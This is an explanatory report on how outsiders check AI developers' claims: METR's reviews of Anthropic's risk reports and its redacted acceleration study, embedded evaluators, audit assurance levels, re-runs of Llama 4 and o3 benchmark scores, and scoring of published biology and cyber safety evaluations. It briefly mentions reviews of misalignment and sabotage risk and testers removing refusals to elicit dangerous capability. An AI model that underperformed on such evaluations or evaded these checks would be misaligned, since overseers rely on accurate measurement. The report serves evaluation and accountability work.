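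Anthropic also had power over publication. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and in the pilot both sides informally understood that Anthropic would check the review only for confidential information. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but it does not seem to have used this right to soften criticism. METR reworded one minor issue in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and made no redactions in the third review, the harshest of the three. Anthropic also let METR tell the public that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

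According to Bowman, METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, which removes one conflict of interest. But Anthropic still decided whether to invite a reviewer and whom, and a less scrupulous company could choose a lenient one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of a risk report, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. METR later got closer access to Anthropic, which gave it more chances to check the company's answers.

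## Evaluators inside the company: Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. Two days earlier, METR staff had begun an eleven-week study inside the company, during which they read a private version of the report and a lot of unpublished data. They could compare Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI was speeding up AI development.

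### A claim in its public and private versions

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarizes METR's account of the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

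METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at two, and "not yet" implied that the company had not reached it. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the true figure could easily be a few tenths higher or lower, the chance that it exceeds two is only a little under half. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which reduces that chance, but someone who read only "not yet" would probably have thought the chance was small. The public claim was a reassuring overclaim because it expressed more certainty than the evidence supported, and writing "probably not yet" would have fixed most of the problem.

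In Anthropic's defense, "not yet" was its best guess, and other parts of the report were frank. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and described an unreleased model that seemed more powerful than its best product. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against biological weapons, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* considered more serious than either. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have left these things out. Omitting the doubt was probably not a deliberate attempt to mislead, but the public did not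 get to read a doubt that Anthropic had put in writing.

### The threshold and its new definition

The threshold concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Anthropic had just redefined it in a version of its framework that took effect in July 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the new definition as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

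According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a model met the threshold in version 3.1 of the framework if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

The new definition is more precise, but stricter in some ways and looser in others. Comparing the current pace with the fastest earlier one makes the threshold harder to reach. Suppose Anthropic's models used to improve by an average of 1 unit a year and now improve by 1.9. If the company had once sustained a pace of 1.2 units, the ratio would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

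The condition about causes may make the threshold easier to reach. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it only to 1.8, which is less than the doubling caused by automation that the older wording gave as an example. Under the new wording, an overall doubling could be enough if AI is plausibly the reason for it. Anthropic also has to count a doubling it only expects, so the threshold can apply earlier.

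Anthropic changed the definition only weeks before it reported its own position under the new one. METR suggested to OpenAI that outsiders see a new threshold before testing begins. That would have been useful here too, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company chose a definition with its latest figures in mind.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. As in its earlier reviews, METR accepted the overall risk rating but had less confidence than Anthropic in one of the claims behind it.

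Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted findings. In her reading, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main product of its eleven weeks of work. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

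The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results.

| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
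| Other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. METR considered most of the alternatives about equally good fits to the data, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what the index can establish. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

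Outsiders who tested only released models could have missed the faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Newer internal models made a lasting increase in the rate of progress look more likely. METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could use it, which put it on the same timeline as the public ones.

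These figures support METR's cautious "plausible" better than Cotra's conclusion that the company has already crossed the threshold. Some are above two and some below, and METR's baseline is an average that may include a slow period, while the threshold uses the fastest earlier pace. Cotra may still be right, particularly if the unpublished evidence is strong, but she had not seen that evidence either.

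Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a version of an Associated Press story, left out some of METR's caution. It summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to the open-ended parts of research.

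### Faster employees and faster progress

METR also collected a much higher estimate from informal Slack polls, in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate doesn't measure the pace of the whole company, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait days for computing power.

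Cotra's calculation helps explain how both numbers could be roughly right. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

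Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of each. Doubling or tripling progress through labor alone would therefore take four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that the multiple is now about ten.

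That is fairly close to the employees' answer of 12, though the assumptions are rough and the polls are even rougher. The calculation shows how easily readers can take a claim to mean more than it does. If a developer announced that AI makes its researchers 12 times faster, many readers would assume that its models were improving 12 times faster, when the best available estimate is about two times. Conversely, a reader who hears that AI has not yet doubled the pace of research may not realize how much of the work it already does.

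### The evidence METR could not publish

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded that explanation without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

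METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the deletions hard to describe without revealing their contents. Cotra says the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the speedup, and Mowshowitz says it includes METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Readers therefore know that METR attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI but can't check how it arrived at that figure.

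Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

McCandlish's argument has some force. Anyone who worries about AI companies racing each other should not want Anthropic to publish instructions for developing AI faster. But the same reason could justify deleting almost anything about how the company does research, including material that is embarrassing or undermines its claims. METR is one of the few outsiders who can tell whether a deletion withholds such instructions or merely protects the company. It had judged the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage reports, and a similar judgment on the deletions from METR's own report would have been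 valuable.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so the redacted pages might not settle the question.

### Who could change METR's text

METR published four documents about Anthropic within three weeks, under three different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, covers a different part of the August report and was written under an older agreement. On November 9, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. The summary also appears in Anthropic's system card.

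| | October 20 review | November 5 review and assessment | November 9 test summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could use | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | The private report, internal data and about 15 interviews | The model, through a programming interface, and some information from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's powers | To block publication or redact any part | To redact any non-public information | To review and edit the text |
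| What METR told readers | No redactions, and no change to its conclusions | Most of the most informative evidence removed | METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text |

Anthropic had the greatest power over the October review but made no redactions. In November its power was narrower, but it used it heavily. This is probably because a review of one document contains few secrets, while a study of how a company trains its models contains many. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence for its conclusions, but readers may see a smaller share of that evidence.

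For the November 5 documents, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. Without that right, a reader might have thought the benchmark index was the whole basis for METR's findings. The right does the company very little harm, because METR can disclose that something is missing without revealing what it is.

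METR wrote the test summary on September 23, before it had finished the larger study, and refers readers to the November 5 assessment for a better-informed view. Anyone who reads only the system card sees an older judgment based on much less information.

METR had used different terms again for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an online summary of that report, each company could redact claims from the material about it, and saw the public report about a week before publication but could not veto it. Any company could also leave silently at any time, and METR would then treat it as never having taken part. This probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to join. But readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was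 finding, so the published results may leave out the worst case.

### Six evaluators with desks at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". The METR staff are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Six of them received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

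Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its announcement names two kinds of information that it can't share publicly: details that would help malicious actors, and commercially sensitive material such as facts about computing power and training. The first kind is fairly easy to define. Commercial sensitivity is much broader, and Anthropic gave it as the reason for most of the deletions in November.

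METR's earlier reviews relied heavily on written answers from Anthropic, at least one of which was wrong. Working inside a company could fix this weakness, because an evaluator with an employee's access can check the records or ask the engineer who did the work.

The November assessment is only a partial test of the new arrangement, because METR did most of the work before October 15. METR had more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR had not asked to try unreleased models for this study, although it tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 under the separate agreement.

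Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes owning no shares in the company they assess. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat the November assessment because its main inputs are secret.

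### Whether METR is too close, too small and powerless

The writer SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that METR is too close to the AI companies, is too small for the job and has no authority over them. The autumn's events provide some evidence on each point.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and uses them for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. If a company withdrew them, much of METR's work would be harder. Evaluators who work in the same office as the people they assess may also come to adopt their views.

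METR's published record is the best evidence of its independence. METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey, reported the miscounted answer, and has now disputed whether the company was below its own threshold. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, so it was apparently willing to change its mind. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the finding that AI has doubled the pace of progress is bad news for safety but may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A finding that was bad for both Anthropic's reputation and its business would be a better test of METR's independence.

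The objection about size is harder to answer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work to examine how an entire company does research. Six embedded staff are a clear improvement, and firms such as Accenture can supply many more people. But Accenture will presumably charge for the work, which could make its staff reluctant to upset the client.

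METR has no authority to make Anthropic answer a question, delay a model or restore a deleted paragraph, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. But METR can publish, which is more than most outside testers could do a year earlier. Criticism from a respected evaluator may change a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but it would have little effect on one that doesn't, and such a company would be unlikely to invite METR in.

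### The arrangement against an audit standard

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, sets a more demanding standard. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as an outside body's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep, secure access to private information. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, so it is not a fully independent standard for judging METR's own work. The paper describes four levels of assurance, or degrees of confidence that an audit can justify.

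| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and mostly trusts the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Spends months on internal records, interviews and repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
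| High | Stays for years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Checks continuously, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | New methods of evasion that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level for all frontier developers and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January, they considered the high level very difficult and the very high level infeasible. They stress that the costs are loose estimates.

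METR's November assessment is closest to the moderate level. Over several months, METR used interviews and internal records, and compared the company's private argument with its public one. It also avoided what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the company's best-known model and overlooks a riskier one used internally. But an auditor at this level would also test the main models, repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the models it examined are the ones in use, whereas METR worked mainly from Anthropic's records and data.

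The embedded arrangement could come closer to the high level, and if it lasts for years it will share one feature of that level. METR already meets part of another requirement, that the auditor's money come from someone other than the company, although the free tokens complicate this. But an auditor at the high level can examine any system or decision, whereas Anthropic could refuse METR's requests, at least during the eleven-week study. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. METR could do this without Anthropic's agreement by listing the requests that Anthropic declined.

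Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and negotiates terms with each one, so METR could publish under three sets of terms in three weeks.

The proposal accepts that public audit reports will have redactions, so it would give the full text to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. At the high level, an oversight body receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit. That would be the most useful addition to Anthropic's arrangement, because someone other than METR could judge whether the redacted evidence supports a speedup of about two and whether Anthropic had good reasons to redact it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and backs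 the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

The delay is easier to fix. METR published its objection nearly twelve weeks after Anthropic published the claim, and most people who read the August report will never see it. Evaluators already working inside Anthropic could read the public and private versions of the next risk report before release and confirm in a sentence or two that no public claim is more certain than its private counterpart. This check would have caught "not yet by a factor of 2" without revealing anything that could help a competitor.

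## Capability scores re-run by outsiders: Llama 4 and OpenAI o3

METR needed Anthropic's permission to check the company's claims about faster research. But once a model is public, anyone who can pay for the computing can run the same test its developer ran and compare the scores. In April 2025, outsiders did this within days for Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3, and both models did much worse than their developers had advertised.

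### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, called LMArena in 2025 and now Arena, is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Meta announced Llama 4 and offered its Maverick model for download on April 5, 2025. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta promoted Maverick as excellent value for money, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417". It did not explain how that version differed from the downloadable one, so readers could easily attribute the experimental version's score to the released model.

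The experimental version ranked second on the site. By April 12, Arena had tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had nearly the same score, so the drop in rank makes the drop in quality look larger than it was. Arena also published over 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell to fifth.

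In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Arena, published rules that limited the leaderboard to models outsiders could access. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions and that the one on Arena was optimized for chat. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters.

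Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed uneven results elsewhere on services that had not yet set the model up properly, and denied that Meta had trained it on test questions. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but his account fits what Arena found. Outside testing supported at least one of Meta's other scores. Meta reported 69.8% for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, got 67%, which is within the margin of error.

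### Picking the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena in the month before it launched Llama 4. Arena did not require developers to publish the scores of versions they did not release.

This could raise a published score even if all the versions were equally good, because each score includes some luck. With 27 identical versions, the highest score should be about two standard errors above the true rating. Arena has cited a score with a margin of error of ±27 points, which is about two standard errors. At that precision, the highest of the 27 scores would be roughly 27 points too high.

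Singh and colleagues simulated gains of over 100 points. Arena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much randomness to simulate, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point advantage wins less than 52% of votes, and the advantage fades as new votes come in. Both sides had a stake, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little, but new votes only correct for luck. If a developer advertises the score of the version voters like best and releases a different one, that score will never apply to the product.

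In mid-2025, Arena began listing the models it had retired and promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. By April 2026, a developer that wanted a score before a model's public launch had to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* adds that Arena will remove the model if the two differ, and that it marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

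Those rules address the Llama 4 problem fairly directly, but developers may still test several private versions and see the results without publishing them. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, which would have put private tests on record, as trial registers do for unpublished drug trials.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 and announced that it had scored just over 25% on these problems, of which earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI's chart also had a shorter bar at about 7%. A forum post titled *o3* guessed that the shorter bar was for a single attempt at each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not explained the taller one.

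OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on April 18. The model and benchmark had the same names in both tests, but little else was the same.

| | OpenAI's test, December 2024 | Epoch AI's test, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased version of o3 | Released version of o3 |
| Problems | Apparently 180 | 290 |
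| Computing per problem | "Aggressive" settings, no amount given | Up to about 100,000 tokens |
| Attempts per problem | Not stated | One |
| Prompt and tools | Internal | Published |
| Score | About 25%, with a second bar at 7% | About 10% |

The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance can't explain it. The change of problems probably can't explain all of it either. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set included those 180 problems, those 45 answers alone would have given o3 a score of 15.5%, even if it failed every added problem.

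In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used better software around the model or more computing. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a test of visual puzzles, that the model itself had changed too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the unreleased version scored 76% on those puzzles with limited computing and 88% with far more, but the released version scored between 41% and 53%. ARC Prize reported both sets of results, so a difference between testers probably doesn't explain the drop.

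OpenAI may well have measured its 25% honestly, but readers of the announcement could not have known that a model they could use would score closer to the lower result in OpenAI's chart. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote before the release that he was fairly sure the public could not get the higher level of performance. He was discussing both o3 and the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI had also published a high score and a low one.

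Outsiders can't always account for a developer's score when they know only some of the test conditions. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, using high reasoning effort and a Python tool. Epoch AI got 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and could not fully explain the difference because it did not know enough about OpenAI's methods.

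### OpenAI's stake in the test

In January 2025, a month after the o3 demonstration, mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath learned more about OpenAI's role in funding them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and did not have it when the benchmark launched in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was involved, and Fortune called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

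According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has the answers can try many settings and report the one that scores best, while its competitors have to take the test without seeing the answers.

Epoch AI responded by preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model had memorized answers, it should do worse on those 50 than on the rest. This comparison would catch only serious cheating, because with a true score of around 25%, a gap smaller than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start.

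Epoch AI kept the right to publish results for any model and used it to publish a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI, its funder, had advertised. Publishing that score is better evidence of independence than a conflict-of-interest statement. But Epoch AI cannot share the benchmark problems OpenAI owns without written permission, so other researchers can't easily check its work.

### How two honest runs can differ

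The tester first chooses a model. A developer may have several versions with the same name, and the version it tests before launch may not be the one it sells.

The tester decides how much computing the model can use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 10 million tokens per FrontierMath problem instead of the usual 1 million. The models' scores rose by about 12 points on average, though the test included only 12 problems. Extra computing made almost no difference on a medical test, so no standard correction can make scores obtained with different amounts of computing comparable.

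Scores also depend on the prompt and the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a well-known programming test by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. But a real user may not be able to tell which answer is right. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, success on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, roughly doubled from the first answer to the last. Without that feedback, it rose by 39%.

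Testers may also leave out tasks. OpenAI ran the released o3 on 477 of the 500 tasks in the same programming test and disclosed this in its launch post. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%.

Finally, scores depend on how the tester marks the answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, raised its overall score for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43 after it started accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Technical failures can also count as wrong answers. Epoch AI once marked 10 of 290 problems wrong for Gemini 3 Pro because Google's service kept returning errors.

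A reproducible claim has to cover all of these choices. OpenAI could have written: "An unreleased version of o3 scored 25% on 180 FrontierMath problems, with up to this many tokens and this many attempts per problem, using our internal scaffold. With one attempt it scored 7%. The released version may score lower." The one-attempt sentence assumes that the shorter bar was for a single attempt. The extra sentences would have fitted under the chart. To repeat the test, an outsider would also need the prompt, the scaffold, the scoring rules and the exact name of the version.

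### Re-running scores in 2026

Newer models have far exceeded the 2025 scores. By mid-2026, Maverick ranked 160th of the 248 models in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, down from 15th of 101 at its release. The best score on ARC Prize's original puzzles had reached 99%.

Outside testing is more organized than it was. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, of which Epoch AI runs 13 itself, including old and new versions of FrontierMath. The other results come from sources such as outside leaderboards and the developers themselves, so a score on an independent website may still be the developer's own. ARC Prize announced a program for verified scores in November 2025, and Arena and Artificial Analysis still publish rankings. Developers sometimes share the work with outside testers. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on FrontierMath 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers,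 which kept OpenAI from marking its own model generously but still let it choose the settings.

In the two 2025 cases, independent results appeared within about a week of release. There seem to be no systematic figures on how long re-runs take now. Re-runs in the first days are also the most likely to contain errors, because services that host a new model often have bugs.

No one seems to have counted how often re-runs disagree with developers' scores for 2026 models. The closest thing is Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models from 2023 to 2025. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's own, and they were 0.7 points higher on average. The comparison would miss an exaggeration of less than about four to six points for a single model. GPQA Diamond is also a simple multiple-choice test, which leaves developers few choices about how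 to run it. Still, these results suggest that developers rarely inflate scores on simple tests, and that the bigger problems come from unusual model versions and test settings.

Outside testers also make mistakes. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults affecting two of its hardest FrontierMath problems and adjusted several models' scores. In June it released a revised version of the whole benchmark, according to systems-analysis.ru.

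### Why safety claims are harder to re-run

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of these results depended on internal testing software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public service did not offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Safety test questions are also often secret, so outsiders can't run the tests and can only score the written report.

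Access to the public model isn't enough to test whether it could help build a weapon. A tester needs a version that doesn't refuse to answer, and developers rarely provide one outside special agreements. Safeguards can also distort a re-run without the tester noticing. Simula reports that Anthropic had added a measure that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, so an outsider's low score could reflect the safeguard rather than the model's ability.

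Claims that safeguards work are easier to test on the public product, but developers can change their safeguards at any time. If an attack succeeds in June, the developer's March claim may have been wrong, or the safeguards may have weakened since. A tester can't tell which without a record of the version in use on each date.

A developer's claim that its model is not dangerous can also be harder for outsiders to challenge than a boast about what the model can do. They can cast doubt on a boast by getting a lower score than the developer did. To challenge a safety claim, they have to get a higher score, which may require more computing or skill than the developer used. SecureBio managed this with o3, when its harder virology test revealed progress that OpenAI's easier version had missed. But an outsider who gets the same low score as the developer has confirmed very little, because both may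 have stopped before the model reached its limit.

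## Outside scoring of published safety reports

Outsiders who can't re-run a safety test can still check whether the results in the developer's report support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, did this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in June 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he found that the companies published test scores, many of them high, but rarely explained why those scores meant that a model was safe. He also thought they were bad at elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can, and so underestimated their models.

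### OpenAI's biology results for o3

OpenAI reported four biology tests and rated o3 below its High threshold, but wrote in its *o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) that several tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of crossing it. Readers therefore need to know why the evidence put o3 just below the threshold.

| Test | What OpenAI reported for o3 |
|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | Above 20% in all five stages once OpenAI had removed the model's refusals. The test was "reaching saturation". |
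| 350 virology questions | Above the human average of 40% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Below the experts' consensus score of 54%. One version did not fall below their median of 42%. |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Below the experts' consensus score of 80%, but above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile |

Stein-Perlman overstated o3's results when he wrote that it matched or substantially beat experts on the last three tests, because it fell short of the consensus score on two of them. But the correction supports his main argument, since whether o3 was better or worse than experts depends on which expert score is used. OpenAI did not say which one it relied on or what result would have changed its conclusion. If 63% is the right comparison for tacit knowledge, ProtocolQA is the only test on which o3 mostly trailed experts.

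OpenAI could reasonably have argued that answering questions well is not the same as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Epoch AI makes a similar point in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, which compares many questions in one widely used benchmark to a science quiz. But by that argument, the tests would be little evidence that a model is either above or below the threshold.

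In July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated a later product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Its scores on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities were similar to o3's, according to Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025). The scores alone evidently did not determine the classification.

None of the comments under Stein-Perlman's June post is identified as a company's reply. One reader asked who decides what a good test is. Another defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. OpenAI's closest thing to an answer was its later remark to METR about undisclosed internal thresholds. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its rating of o3, but readers of the card had no way to check them.

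Its cybersecurity claim has the same gap. OpenAI wrote that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but did not say what success rate would be sufficient. With 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 solved 59% of them. OpenAI had much better evidence from a simulated attack on a small online retailer's network, in which o3 never succeeded unless the testers gave it part of the solution.

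### What a public document can reveal

A careful reader can check whether a developer defined its terms, compared its scores with something meaningful and drew a conclusion that follows. Comparing successive reports can reveal more. When reporting on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic warned that one biology benchmark could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not mention this warning for Claude 4.

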